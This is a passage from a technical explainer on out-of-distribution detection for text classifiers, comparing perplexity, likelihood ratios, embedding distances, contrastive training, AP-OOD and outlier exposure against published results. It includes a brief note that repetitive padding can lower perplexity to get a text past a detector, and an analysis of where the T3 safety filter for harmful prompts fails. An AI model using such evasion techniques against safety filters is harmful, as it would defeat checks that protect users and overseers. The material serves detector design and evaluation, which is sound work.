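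A detector that uses the total log-probability, without averaging over tokens, mostly measures length. A 200-token review with a perplexity of 20 has a total log-probability of about −599, while a 10-token headline with a perplexity of 100 has one of about −46. The total makes the review look far more unusual, although the model predicted its tokens better on average. Arora and colleagues found this effect in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. With a language model trained on IMDB, total probability had an AUROC near zero against the short SST-2 excerpts, while perplexity from the same model reached 96.9%.

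### Perplexity against the classifier's confidence

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with MSP on 14 pairs of training data and outside text. For each training set, they fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as a classifier and GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as a language model. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the six pairs of sentiment datasets and the two pairs of topic datasets.

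| Training data | Outside text | Perplexity | MSP | Classifier's accuracy on outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.4 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 93.2 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | no correct label |
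| Four Wikipedia topics | Ten other Wikipedia topics | 75.4 | 88.8 | no correct label |

The remaining six pairs came from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity did better on five of them, and on 11 of the 14 pairs overall.

The SST-2 classifier labels 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, so high confidence in those labels is warranted, and MSP separates the Yelp reviews from movie reviews little better than chance. Perplexity separates them almost perfectly because their vocabulary and style differ. At a threshold that catches 95% of the Yelp reviews, perplexity wrongly flags 5.2% of the movie excerpts, while MSP flags 83%. However, flagging the Yelp reviews discards many correct answers, so Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be better than detecting the new text when the background changes but the labels still apply.

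Some of the highest scores may be due to differences in formatting. The usual version of SST-2 is in lower case with a space before each punctuation mark, while IMDB and Yelp reviews have normal capitals and spacing. A language model fine-tuned on SST-2 would therefore give ordinary capital letters a low probability. All four sentiment pairs that include SST-2 have a perplexity AUROC of about 97% or more, compared with 78% and 87% for the two pairs that don't. The lower figures may be a better guide to performance in a service where reviews and news arrive in the same format.

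### Why the ranking reverses for news topics

The reversal between sentiment and topics follows from the distinction between background shift, a change in features unrelated to the label, and semantic shift, a change in the features that determine it. If the two kinds of feature are independent, the log-probability of a text is a sum:

log p(x) = log p(semantic features) + log p

An ideal classifier's confidence depends only on the first term. Moving from SST-2 to IMDB or Yelp mostly changes the second term, and therefore the perplexity.

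The news topics all come from one outlet, HuffPost, so the style stays much the same while the subjects change. The change in subject affects the first term, but the second still varies from article to article for reasons unrelated to the new topics. Perplexity includes all that variation, which can hide a change in a few topic words, whereas the classifier has learned to ignore most of it.

Arora and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial data for which they knew the exact probabilities. When they changed enough of the semantic features, the classifier's confidence still detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the exact probability did, so a better language model would not fully solve the problem. In another test, they appended unrelated text to SST-2 excerpts, using Wikipedia articles for the in-distribution examples and online comments for the out-of-distribution ones.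 Perplexity's advantage grew as the appended text got longer.

But two topic pairs are weak evidence for a general rule. On the news pair, a simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both groups reached only 72%, less than MSP, so the two groups of topics must overlap heavily in vocabulary. On the Wikipedia pair, perplexity had a lower AUROC than MSP but also a lower false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outside texts. The larger version of RoBERTa did much better on IMDB against Yelp, perhaps because it retained more background information.

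None of the 14 pairs compares movie reviews with news. The results for background shift suggest that perplexity should do well on the rate-rise story and less well on the awards report. The plot summary may be as predictable as a review to a model fine-tuned on full-length reviews.

### How unusual text can get a high probability

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and text can be predictable without resembling the training data, most simply when it repeats itself. In one test, Arora and colleagues appended "and true is true" five times to sentences from a reasoning dataset. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6% for detecting the altered sentences, which means that an altered sentence had lower perplexity than an original one in about 80% of comparisons.

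Suppose a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 50, and the four-word phrase is added to it five times. If the first copy is as hard to predict as the sentence, and the model gives each token of the other four copies a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 11, because the 16 easy tokens each count as much in the average as the 24 difficult ones. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could use repetition to get a text past such a detector. Small changes are also hard to detect with perplexity, which reached only 53.5% on movie reviews that annotators had edited to reverse their sentiment.

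The same problem is more dramatic in images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the model gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood (the probability, or probability density, that a model gives an input) than its own training images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the training images 3.386, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A model trained on clothing pictures likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. The effect appeared in three types of generative model, but a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

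This can happen even though training raises the likelihood of the training images, because the most probable outcome of a random process need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Similarly, a simple, uniform image can be more probable than any individual training image and still be unlike all of them. For one type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data.

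A detector can flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this idea on images. The same method should also catch a text that repeats one phrase until its perplexity is below that of nearly every review. The method fails when out-of-distribution inputs have likelihoods in the same range as in-distribution ones, as happened in the paper with a model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR images.

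News could cause a similar problem for a language model fine-tuned on reviews. The model was pretrained on a great deal of other text, and brief fine-tuning does not erase what it learned. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that a statement's perplexity under the language model OLMo closely tracked how often its word sequences occurred in the model's pretraining data. "Raised interest rates by a quarter of a point" is a stock phrase in financial news, so even a model fine-tuned on reviews may give it a high probability.

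### Dividing by a second probability

Likelihood ratios correct for predictability by comparing two models. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) assumed that every input combines a "background" part, common to many kinds of data, with a part specific to the training data. In their example for text, the background is frequent function words, such as "the" and "of", and the specific part is the words that carry meaning. Film vocabulary would not be background in this sense, because it is specific to the reviews.

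The method trains one model on the familiar data and another to capture only the general part. With higher values meaning more unusual, the anomaly score is

score(x) = log p_general(x) − log p_familiar(x)

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the score is a sum of differences, one for each token. Only tokens to which the two models give different probabilities affect the score. If both models give "of" a probability of 0.3 in some position, for example, that token adds zero.

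To get the general model, Ren and colleagues trained a copy of the first model on corrupted data, typically replacing 10 to 20% of the symbols at random. This destroys much of the specific structure but keeps overall statistics such as how common each symbol is. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 9% to 99% for telling clothing pictures from digits, and from about 10% to 93% for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. The AUROC rose from 63% to 76% on DNA sequences from newly discovered bacteria, where the likelihood had depended mostly on the overall mix of the four DNA letters. They did not test the method on text.

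*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objected that the method needs an extra model with two settings to tune, and that the common parts cancel only if both models capture them equally well. A pretrained language model removes some of this difficulty because it can act as the general model without further training.

### The fine-tuned model against its base

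Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divided the probability from the original language model, called the base model, by the probability from its fine-tuned version:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio means that the text is less probable as a review than as general writing. In statistical theory, the best possible score is the text's true probability as outside text divided by its true probability as a review. The distribution of outside text is unknown, so the base model approximates it. Zhang and colleagues point out that using only the fine-tuned model's probability amounts to assuming that outside text consists of random strings, which describes news poorly.

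The ratio also cancels much of the effect of length, because both probabilities are products of the same number of factors. Its *T*-th root is a per-token value equal to the fine-tuned model's perplexity divided by the base model's. The perplexities in this table are invented.

| Text | Perplexity, fine-tuned model | Perplexity, base model | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed review | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
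| The plot summary | 45 | 50 | 0.9 |
| The awards report | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| The rate-rise story | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |

The rate-rise story has the lowest perplexity of the four texts, but the ratio ranks it as the most unusual because fine-tuning on reviews made it harder to predict. A threshold of 1 on the ratio flags both news articles and accepts the review. It also wrongly accepts the plot summary, since fine-tuning on reviews helps a model predict descriptions of plots too.

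Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with the large language models Llama 2 and Mistral. In their tests with sentiment data, they fine-tuned the models on posts from 20 Newsgroups and used movie reviews from SST-2 and IMDB as the outside text, which reverses the case of a movie-review model flagging other text. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Outside text | Fine-tuned model's total probability | Ratio |
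|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| HuffPost news | 1.4 | 100.0 |

The large improvement is measured against the total probability, not perplexity. Zhang and colleagues explain that SST-2 excerpts get higher totals because they are much shorter than newsgroup posts. Perplexity averages over tokens, which might have removed much of the gap. The test is also easy, since an earlier method based on embeddings had already scored 99% or more on all three. The results show that the ratio can separate reviews from a very different kind of text. It may well do so with the roles reversed, but the image results are a reason not to assume it will.

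The harder tests used short requests to digital assistants, where the outside text was a new kind of request. On SNIPS, a set of voice commands with two of the seven kinds held out, the ratio raised the AUROC from 91% to 99%. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of familiar request, the ratio raised the AUROC from 82% to 92%, but a method that used the labels reached 98%. An earlier study computed the same ratio with GPT-2 and found it worse than another method. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models.

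Larger models did not always help. In one of four spam tests, on text messages, the ratio did worse than the plain probability, with an AUROC of 87% against 96%. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio's AUROC fell to 81%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because spammers misspell words on purpose. Misspellings are improbable under both models, so dividing one probability by the other cancels out the low probability that would have flagged the message. A movie-review detector that uses the ratio could miss a garbled web page for the same reason, and high perplexity would be the better warning. On the Enron collection of emails, where the spam is closer to ordinary prose, the ratio raised the AUROC from 72% to 99%.

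The ratio also failed on some questions put to specialised chatbots. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, it had an AUROC of only 13% on general yes-or-no questions. Scoring the model's answer instead of the question raised the AUROC to 61%. Zhang and colleagues think the ratio failed because the questions are short. But the commands in SNIPS are also short, so length can't be the whole explanation.

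### Results from 2026

Work on detecting AI-written text supports the idea that news is predictable enough to need the correction. Detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, and *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that this causes them to wrongly flag formal human writing. Dividing by the probability from a model of human text raised the AUROC against *New York Times* articles from 84% to 99%, but made the detector worse at recognising text from different AI systems.

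*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), lists the ratio between the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its base model give a text among current methods for text. It also describes follow-up work on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Researchers have used the added weights themselves to detect unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, so one copy of a model can supply both probabilities, with the added weights switched on or off.

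Each text still has to pass through the language model twice, as well as through the sentiment classifier. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such methods for requiring a prohibitive amount of computation and for assuming that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. That assumption fails for the spam messages. The extra computation matters less for a service that handles few texts or already runs a large language model.

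Perplexity alone did poorly in a test by Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*. They gave other kinds of text to a model trained to summarise BBC news articles and measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. The AUROC was 83% for Reddit posts but only 42% for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and it averaged 64% over four collections. These figures don't carry over directly to a review detector, which would measure the perplexity of the incoming text rather than of a model's own output. In the same test, the four methods that compared the summaries' embeddings with those from the training data averaged between 86% and 96%.

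## Measuring distance from the training texts

Another kind of detector measures how far the embedding of an incoming text is from the embeddings of the training reviews. The greater the distance, the higher the text's anomaly score.

Measuring distance uses information that the classifier's probabilities leave out. The base version of RoBERTa represents a text by 768 numbers, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on only one weighted sum of them, the gap between the two logits. An awards report can have a large gap because it contains the word "won" and still differ from every review in the other 767 directions.

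### From an embedding to an anomaly score

The network starts with a list of numbers for each token, and each layer mixes information from the other tokens into that list. By the last layer, the list for "won" in the awards report also reflects the awards and the $80 million. To get one embedding for the whole text, developers either average the lists of all the tokens or take the list for a special marker at the start. Uppaal and colleagues tried both with RoBERTa and got almost identical detection results.

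The simplest score would be the straight-line distance from the average embedding of the training reviews. This works badly if reviews vary much more in some directions than in others, because a large step in a direction where reviews vary a lot means little. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With *h* for the text's embedding and μ for the average, the squared distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

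Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Since the reviews have two labels, the detector usually computes one average for positive reviews and one for negative reviews, shares a single Σ between them, and keeps the smaller result:

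score(x) = min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with a variance of 4 along a wide axis and 0.25 along a narrow one. A point 4 units from the average along the wide axis has a squared distance of 4²/4 = 4. A point 2 units from the average along the narrow axis has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is closer to the average in a straight line, but it is four standard deviations away, while the first is two. The table places the four example texts in this space, using invented coordinates and a single average at zero.

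| Text | Wide axis | Narrow axis | Straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot summary | −3 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| The mixed review | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The awards report | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| The rate-rise story | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 16.0 |

Straight-line distance ranks the review as the most unusual of the four texts. If reviews follow a normal distribution in this space, 95% of them have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6.0. A threshold of 6.0 flags both news articles and accepts the review and the plot summary. The plot summary's coordinates are based on the assumption that some reviews consist mostly of plot.

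A real model's covariance matrix has hundreds of thousands of entries, so estimating it takes many texts. Zhou and colleagues estimated theirs for SST-2 from 872 excerpts, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in each embedding from the large version of RoBERTa. So few excerpts can't vary in all 1,024 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. They used the pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores every direction in which the excerpts don't vary. In principle, a news sentence that differed from the average excerpt only in those directions would score zero, but their detector still worked well.

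The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud of reviews. The detector scales every embedding to length 1, giving *z*, and measures the distance from the text to its *k*-th nearest training review:

score(x) = ‖z − z_k‖

The score ranges from 0, when the embeddings point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Its square equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so ranking by cosine similarity gives the same order.

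Uppaal and colleagues got their best results with *k* = 1, comparing each text with only the closest training text. But if the training data accidentally includes one news article, similar articles will have a close neighbour and the detector won't flag them. The detector also has to store and search the embeddings of all the training reviews, whereas a Mahalanobis detector needs only the averages and one matrix. Safety researchers also compute such distances on a model's internal activations to look for unusual behaviour.

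### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning improves the classifier but can make its embeddings much worse for detection. Uppaal and colleagues measured this by training RoBERTa on IMDB and using SST-2 excerpts as the outside text. The table gives the percentage of outside texts the detector misses when it accepts 95% of IMDB reviews.

| Passes over the training data | Accuracy on IMDB | Misses, Mahalanobis | Misses, nearest neighbour |
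|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 50.0 | 0.4 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 93.8 | 25.4 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 34.4 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 61.8 | 74.1 |

The nine training passes after the first more than doubled the Mahalanobis miss rate but hardly changed accuracy. The paper recommends stopping training early if one model has to both classify sentiment and flag text that is not a review.

Results were similar with 20 Newsgroups as the training data. The pretrained model missed 1.2% of IMDB reviews and essentially none of the texts from six other outside collections, including HuffPost news. After ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning, it missed between 9% and 29% of the texts, depending on the collection.

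The effect reversed when all the texts came from one news source. Uppaal and colleagues divided HuffPost's articles by topic, trained on some topics and used others, such as sports, food and science, as the outside text. With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained model missed 93.9% of articles on the unseen topics, hardly better than the 95% expected from random scores. The fine-tuned model missed 46.7%. (This figure may belong to a different training method, because the main results give identical numbers for both. The paper's pass-by-pass results put ordinary fine-tuning at 47.9%.)

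Both results follow from how the embeddings are arranged. RoBERTa is pretrained to predict hidden words, and genre, style and format all help with that, so texts from one source end up close together whatever their label. Before fine-tuning, the average embeddings of positive and negative IMDB reviews were only 0.6 degrees apart, while a typical review was about 6 degrees from the average for its label. Positive and negative reviews formed one cluster, and SST-2 excerpts fell outside it. HuffPost articles on sports and on politics also share a cluster, so distance from that cluster can't reveal a new topic.

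Fine-tuning splits the cluster by label. The average embeddings of positive and negative IMDB reviews were 87 degrees apart after one pass and 130 degrees apart after ten. The gradient from the cross-entropy loss is a multiple of *u* − *v*, so training pushes embeddings along the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. Nothing in the loss keeps IMDB reviews apart from other texts, so an SST-2 excerpt that praises a film can end up near the positive IMDB reviews. Uppaal and colleagues describe outside texts that fit neither group as landing between the clusters.

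For classifiers that sort news by topic, fine-tuning makes articles on new topics easier to detect. It gathers each known topic into its own cluster, and an article on a new topic doesn't fit any of them well. Before fine-tuning, new-topic articles were only 0.1 degrees further from the closest known topic than articles on known topics were. One pass of fine-tuning increased the gap to about 12 degrees.

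The pretrained model's 0.4% miss rate is a problem for a movie-review service, because SST-2 excerpts are movie reviews too, and a detector that catches 99.6% of them rejects nearly every short review it receives. The detector probably separates SST-2 from IMDB partly by length and partly by SST-2's lower-case text and spaced punctuation. A detector built this way on IMDB might well flag all four example texts, including the mixed review, because each is a single sentence. Its developers would need training reviews in the lengths and formats that the service receives.

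The pretrained model also can't label reviews, since its accuracy on IMDB is 50%. One solution is to keep the original model for detection and use the fine-tuned one for sentiment, but this requires running two networks on each text. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new last layer takes less computation, but on 20 Newsgroups this reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

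### Contrastive training

Zhou and colleagues changed the fine-tuning itself, using only the labelled training texts. They added a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for placing texts with the same label close together and texts with different labels far apart. Texts with the other label thus stand in for unfamiliar text. For each review in a training batch, their preferred version adds two terms:

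- the average squared distance to reviews with the same label;
- the average of max(0, ξ − squared distance) over reviews with the other label.

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two same-label reviews in the batch. If ξ is 9, a positive and a negative review with a squared distance of 5 add 9 − 5 = 4 to their part of the loss, while a positive and a negative review with a squared distance of 12 add nothing. Training minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a multiple of this loss.

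The reasoning is that the first term makes each cluster very tight. When the reviews in a cluster hardly vary, even a text that differs modestly from them is many standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is high.

The test most similar to telling reviews from news used the WMT16 sentences, which are probably news. The table again gives the miss rate (%) at 95% acceptance. The nearest-neighbour column uses cosine similarity.

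| Training data | Fine-tuning | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 17.2 | 20.2 |
| SST-2 | Contrastive | 64.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 50.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Contrastive | 53.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Changing the score made a large difference even without contrastive training. The ordinary IMDB classifier missed half of the translation-test sentences with MSP but only 1.2% with Mahalanobis distance, so its embeddings still contained the information needed to recognise them. Uppaal and colleagues found a 61.8% miss rate after ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB, but they used a smaller version of RoBERTa, and their outside texts were movie reviews with the same two labels, which are much closer to the training texts than translation-test sentences are.

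Averaged over all six outside collections, contrastive training lowered the Mahalanobis miss rate from 18.3% to 0.6% for SST-2 and from 0.7% to zero for IMDB. The miss rate fell most on 20 Newsgroups posts with SST-2 as the training data, from 39.5% to zero. Classification accuracy changed by no more than a tenth of a point. MSP improved little or not at all, which makes sense because contrastive training tightened the clusters without making the predicted probabilities less extreme.

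Zhou and colleagues also tried a standard supervised contrastive loss, which compares cosine similarities and has no margin. With this loss, the average miss rate rose to 26.6% for SST-2 and 2.0% for IMDB, worse than with no contrastive loss. They point out that it produces very small gradients once the labels are reasonably well separated, so training stops pushing them apart.

Contrastive training has been less successful elsewhere. When Uppaal and colleagues tested it on a newsgroup classifier, the classifier missed 38% of HuffPost news, while the pretrained model without fine-tuning missed none. They didn't test it on a movie-review classifier. Zhou and colleagues themselves found that it helped little in detecting a new class from a familiar source. When they held out one newsgroup topic, contrastive training raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 77.2% to 78.5%.

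None of the outside collections for SST-2 and IMDB was about films. The near-zero miss rates suggest that the method would flag the rate-rise story, but they are little evidence that it would flag the awards report or the plot summary.

### Embeddings from larger language models

RoBERTa's pretrained embeddings point in very similar directions. IMDB reviews were on average only 6 degrees from the mean embedding for their label, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Raw cosine similarities therefore differ little between familiar and unfamiliar texts. This may be why, before fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour score missed 21% of SST-2 excerpts while Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction, missed 0.4%.

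Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) studied the larger LLaMA language models in *How good are LLMs at out-of-distribution detection?* According to Ganguly and colleagues' summary, the study found that simple distance measures work well on embeddings from large language models because these embeddings are more isotropic, meaning they spread out more evenly in all directions. If embeddings vary equally in every direction, the covariance matrix Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and Mahalanobis distance from a single average ranks texts exactly as straight-line distance does. A detector could then use straight-line distance without estimating Σ, which is a large matrix.

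Newer embeddings do not always vary equally in every direction. Ganguly and colleagues tested embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, and found an AUROC of 94% for Mahalanobis distance and 73% for straight-line distance. The two AUROCs would have been the same if the safe texts had varied equally in every direction.

### Looking at tokens before averaging them

Averaging the numbers that represent a text's tokens can remove the feature that makes the text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no measure of distance between averages can distinguish them.

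AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. The detector learns a direction *w*, computes the product *w*·*z* for each token *z*, and turns these products into weights with a softmax, so tokens that point along *w* count for more. It then compares the weighted average of the products in the new text with their weighted average over all the tokens in the training texts.

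With *w* = (1, 1), the familiar tokens in the toy case have products of 2 and −2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is about 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have a product of 0, so their weighted average is also 0. The squared difference from the training texts is near zero for a familiar text and about 3.7 for an unfamiliar one.

The full method uses many learned directions and adds up the squared differences. Training adjusts the directions to make this total small for familiar texts. The loss also penalises short directions, because otherwise training could simply shrink them all to zero. The setting β controls how strongly the weights favour particular tokens. At β = 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many directions as numbers in the embedding, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance on the averages.

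Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on their BBC summarisation model and on one that translates English into French. They measured distances on two sets of embeddings, those of the incoming text and those of the generated text. The table gives the average miss rate at 95% acceptance, in percent.

| Task and embeddings | AP-OOD | Mahalanobis on averages | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, incoming text | 4.67 | 39.69 | 27.84 (Deep SVDD) |
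| Summarisation, generated text | 16.26 | 41.51 | 32.33 (Deep SVDD) |
| Translation, incoming text | 75.25 | 80.49 | 80.27 (nearest neighbour) |
| Translation, generated text | 70.37 | 84.28 | 77.08 (perplexity) |

The paper's headline results are a fall from 27.84% to 4.67% on summarisation, compared with Deep SVDD, and from 77.08% to 70.37% on translation, compared with perplexity. Deep SVDD is an earlier method that trains a small network to map familiar texts into as small a sphere as possible. Perplexity doesn't use embeddings. The middle column better shows what AP-OOD gains over Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens.

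AP-OOD's most impressive result was on news from other outlets. Mahalanobis distance on the incoming text missed 92% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which closely resemble BBC articles, while AP-OOD missed 13%. AP-OOD missed almost none of the Reddit posts and casual conversations, but Mahalanobis distance also caught nearly all of those.

AP-OOD's average on translation combines very different results. Working from the generated text, AP-OOD missed 26% of texts about information technology, 88% of legal texts and 94% of one collection of news sentences. That news collection came from the same series of translation competitions as the training data, which may explain why it was hard to detect. Hofmann and colleagues also discuss why perplexity was competitive on translation but poor on summarisation. A source sentence leaves a translator little choice of words, so a translation that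 the model finds hard to predict is a sign that the source is unfamiliar. Uncertainty about the wording of a summary is weaker evidence that the article is unfamiliar, because an article has many equally good summaries.

In these tests, the researchers trained AP-OOD's directions only on familiar texts, but they chose its settings by checking candidates against a general collection of web text, so the method had some help from outside examples. It is slower than Mahalanobis distance but still much faster than running the text through the network. The researchers also found it hard to tell which words made a text unusual by looking at which tokens received the most weight.

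A movie-review detector might gain most from AP-OOD on long texts. If 10 tokens about interest rates appear in a 200-token review, they make up only 5% of a plain average, but a learned direction could give them most of the weight. In a 15-word sentence such as the rate-rise story, nearly all the words are unusual for a review, so averaging dilutes them less.

### Typical prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly et al., 2026) applies the same approach to language model safety. Its system, T3, learns only what ordinary, safe prompts look like and flags anything that differs too much from them, whereas safety filters usually learn from examples of harmful prompts.

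Here, "typical" texts are those that lie in a thin shell around the average. In a space with many dimensions, hardly any texts lie close to the average itself, because each differs from it a little in many directions. The paper shows this with 10,000 safe prompts, whose distances from their average closely followed the pattern expected of 1,024 independent normal variables. For such variables, the distance averages 32 standard deviations, and 90% of points lie between about 30.8 and 33.2.

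T3 describes each prompt's position by its neighbours rather than by its distance from the centre. Three pretrained encoders each turn the prompt into an embedding. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe training prompt, just large enough to contain its *k* nearest fellow training prompts. It draws a ball around the new prompt in the same way, using the other prompts in the test batch. It then computes four numbers:

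- precision: 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one training prompt's ball, otherwise 0;
- density: how many of those balls contain it, scaled by *k* and the number of training prompts;
- recall: the share of training prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball;
- coverage: 1 if that ball contains at least one training prompt, otherwise 0.

The three encoders together give 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted to the same 12 numbers for safe prompts then produces the anomaly score.

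The paper's FPR@95 is FAR95, here the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, and not the miss rate used in the AP-OOD paper. T3 had a FAR95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, and 3.5% on Davidson and colleagues' collection of abusive posts. Ganguly and colleagues compare these rates with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a safety model they call the best baseline. In their own results, however, Perspective API did better than DuoGuard, with 51.7% and 10.7%. It also beat T3 on one of the six toxicity benchmarks, with 14% against 17%.

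T3 did worse on some sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Its FAR95 was 16–17% on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but 78–88% on two other sets.

The low error rates also depend on the test batch, because recall and coverage compare each prompt with the others in its batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measures, FAR95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35% on the benchmarks used for this check. If many harmful prompts of one kind arrive together, each has close neighbours in the batch, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. But a lone news article in a stream of reviews would have reviews as its nearest neighbours in the batch, so its ball would have to reach them and would probably contain training reviews too. A review service should therefore not expect the 1–2% figure without testing on a realistic mixture of reviews and other text.

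Simpler distance scores did much worse on toxic text. Nearest-neighbour distance had a FAR95 of 81–94% on the six toxicity benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 62–73% on them, well below the 94% in the smaller comparison of safe and toxic texts. Distance from the training texts doesn't measure harm, and a toxic message can share its subject and much of its language with a safe one.

Differences in subject were far easier to detect. Ganguly and colleagues report that when the familiar texts were mathematical problems and the outside texts were about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly all the methods, including the older ones, did extremely well. The rate-rise story is similarly far in subject from movie reviews, but the awards report is not.

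The contents of the training set matter as much as the score. Ganguly and colleagues tested detectors on paired chatbot responses, treating the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. The "safe" responses contained a lot of profanity, and some pairs differed by as little as one word. No method distinguished the two groups significantly better than chance. A detector could likewise fail to flag the plot summary, because full-length reviews retell so much plot. Removing the descriptive sentences from the training reviews, as Pang and Lee did for classification, might help a distance-based detector flag it, but the detector might then also flag real reviews that mostly retell the story.

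## Training on examples of text to refuse

The detectors described so far learn almost entirely from reviews. A developer can also train the classifier on examples of text it should refuse. Nobody can collect every kind of text that might arrive, so this works only if training on some kinds of non-review text helps the classifier refuse other kinds.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called outlier exposure. The classifier keeps its two labels but learns to be unsure about a large, varied collection of texts from outside its task. For a movie-review classifier, the steps are:

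1. Train the classifier on labelled reviews as usual.
2. Collect outside texts, such as sentences from Wikipedia. They need no labels.
3. Continue training on a mixture of reviews and outside texts.
4. For each review, compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
5. For each outside text, compute a second loss, which is lowest when "positive" and "negative" each have a probability of 50%.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the two losses together.

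The detector then flags texts with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), as before. With *p* for the probability of "positive", the training loss is

loss = average over reviews of [−log p(correct label)] + λ × average over outside texts of [−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)]

λ controls how much weight the outside texts get in training. Hendrycks and colleagues used 1.0 for text, which they chose so that accuracy on familiar data would hardly change.

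Suppose the classifier gives the awards report a 98% probability of being positive, as in the invented example earlier. If that text were in the outside collection, its second loss would be −½ log 0.98 − ½ log 0.02, or 1.97. A probability of 55% would give a loss of 0.70, just above the minimum of 0.69, which occurs at an even split. The slope of this loss is *p* − ½ with respect to the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one. The slope is 0.48 for the confident prediction and 0.05 for the unsure one, so training corrects confident predictions much more strongly.

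*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) replaces the second loss with the distance from an even split, |p − ½| + |(1 − p) − ½|. This is 0.96 for the confident prediction (98%) and 0.10 for the unsure one (55%). The paper also adds a term that keeps the classifier's average confidence on familiar examples close to its training accuracy, and reports better detection than the original method on both images and text. However, the distance loss is slow to correct very confident predictions on texts like the awards report, because its slope with respect to the logits is only 0.04 at 98%, compared with 0.50 at 55%.

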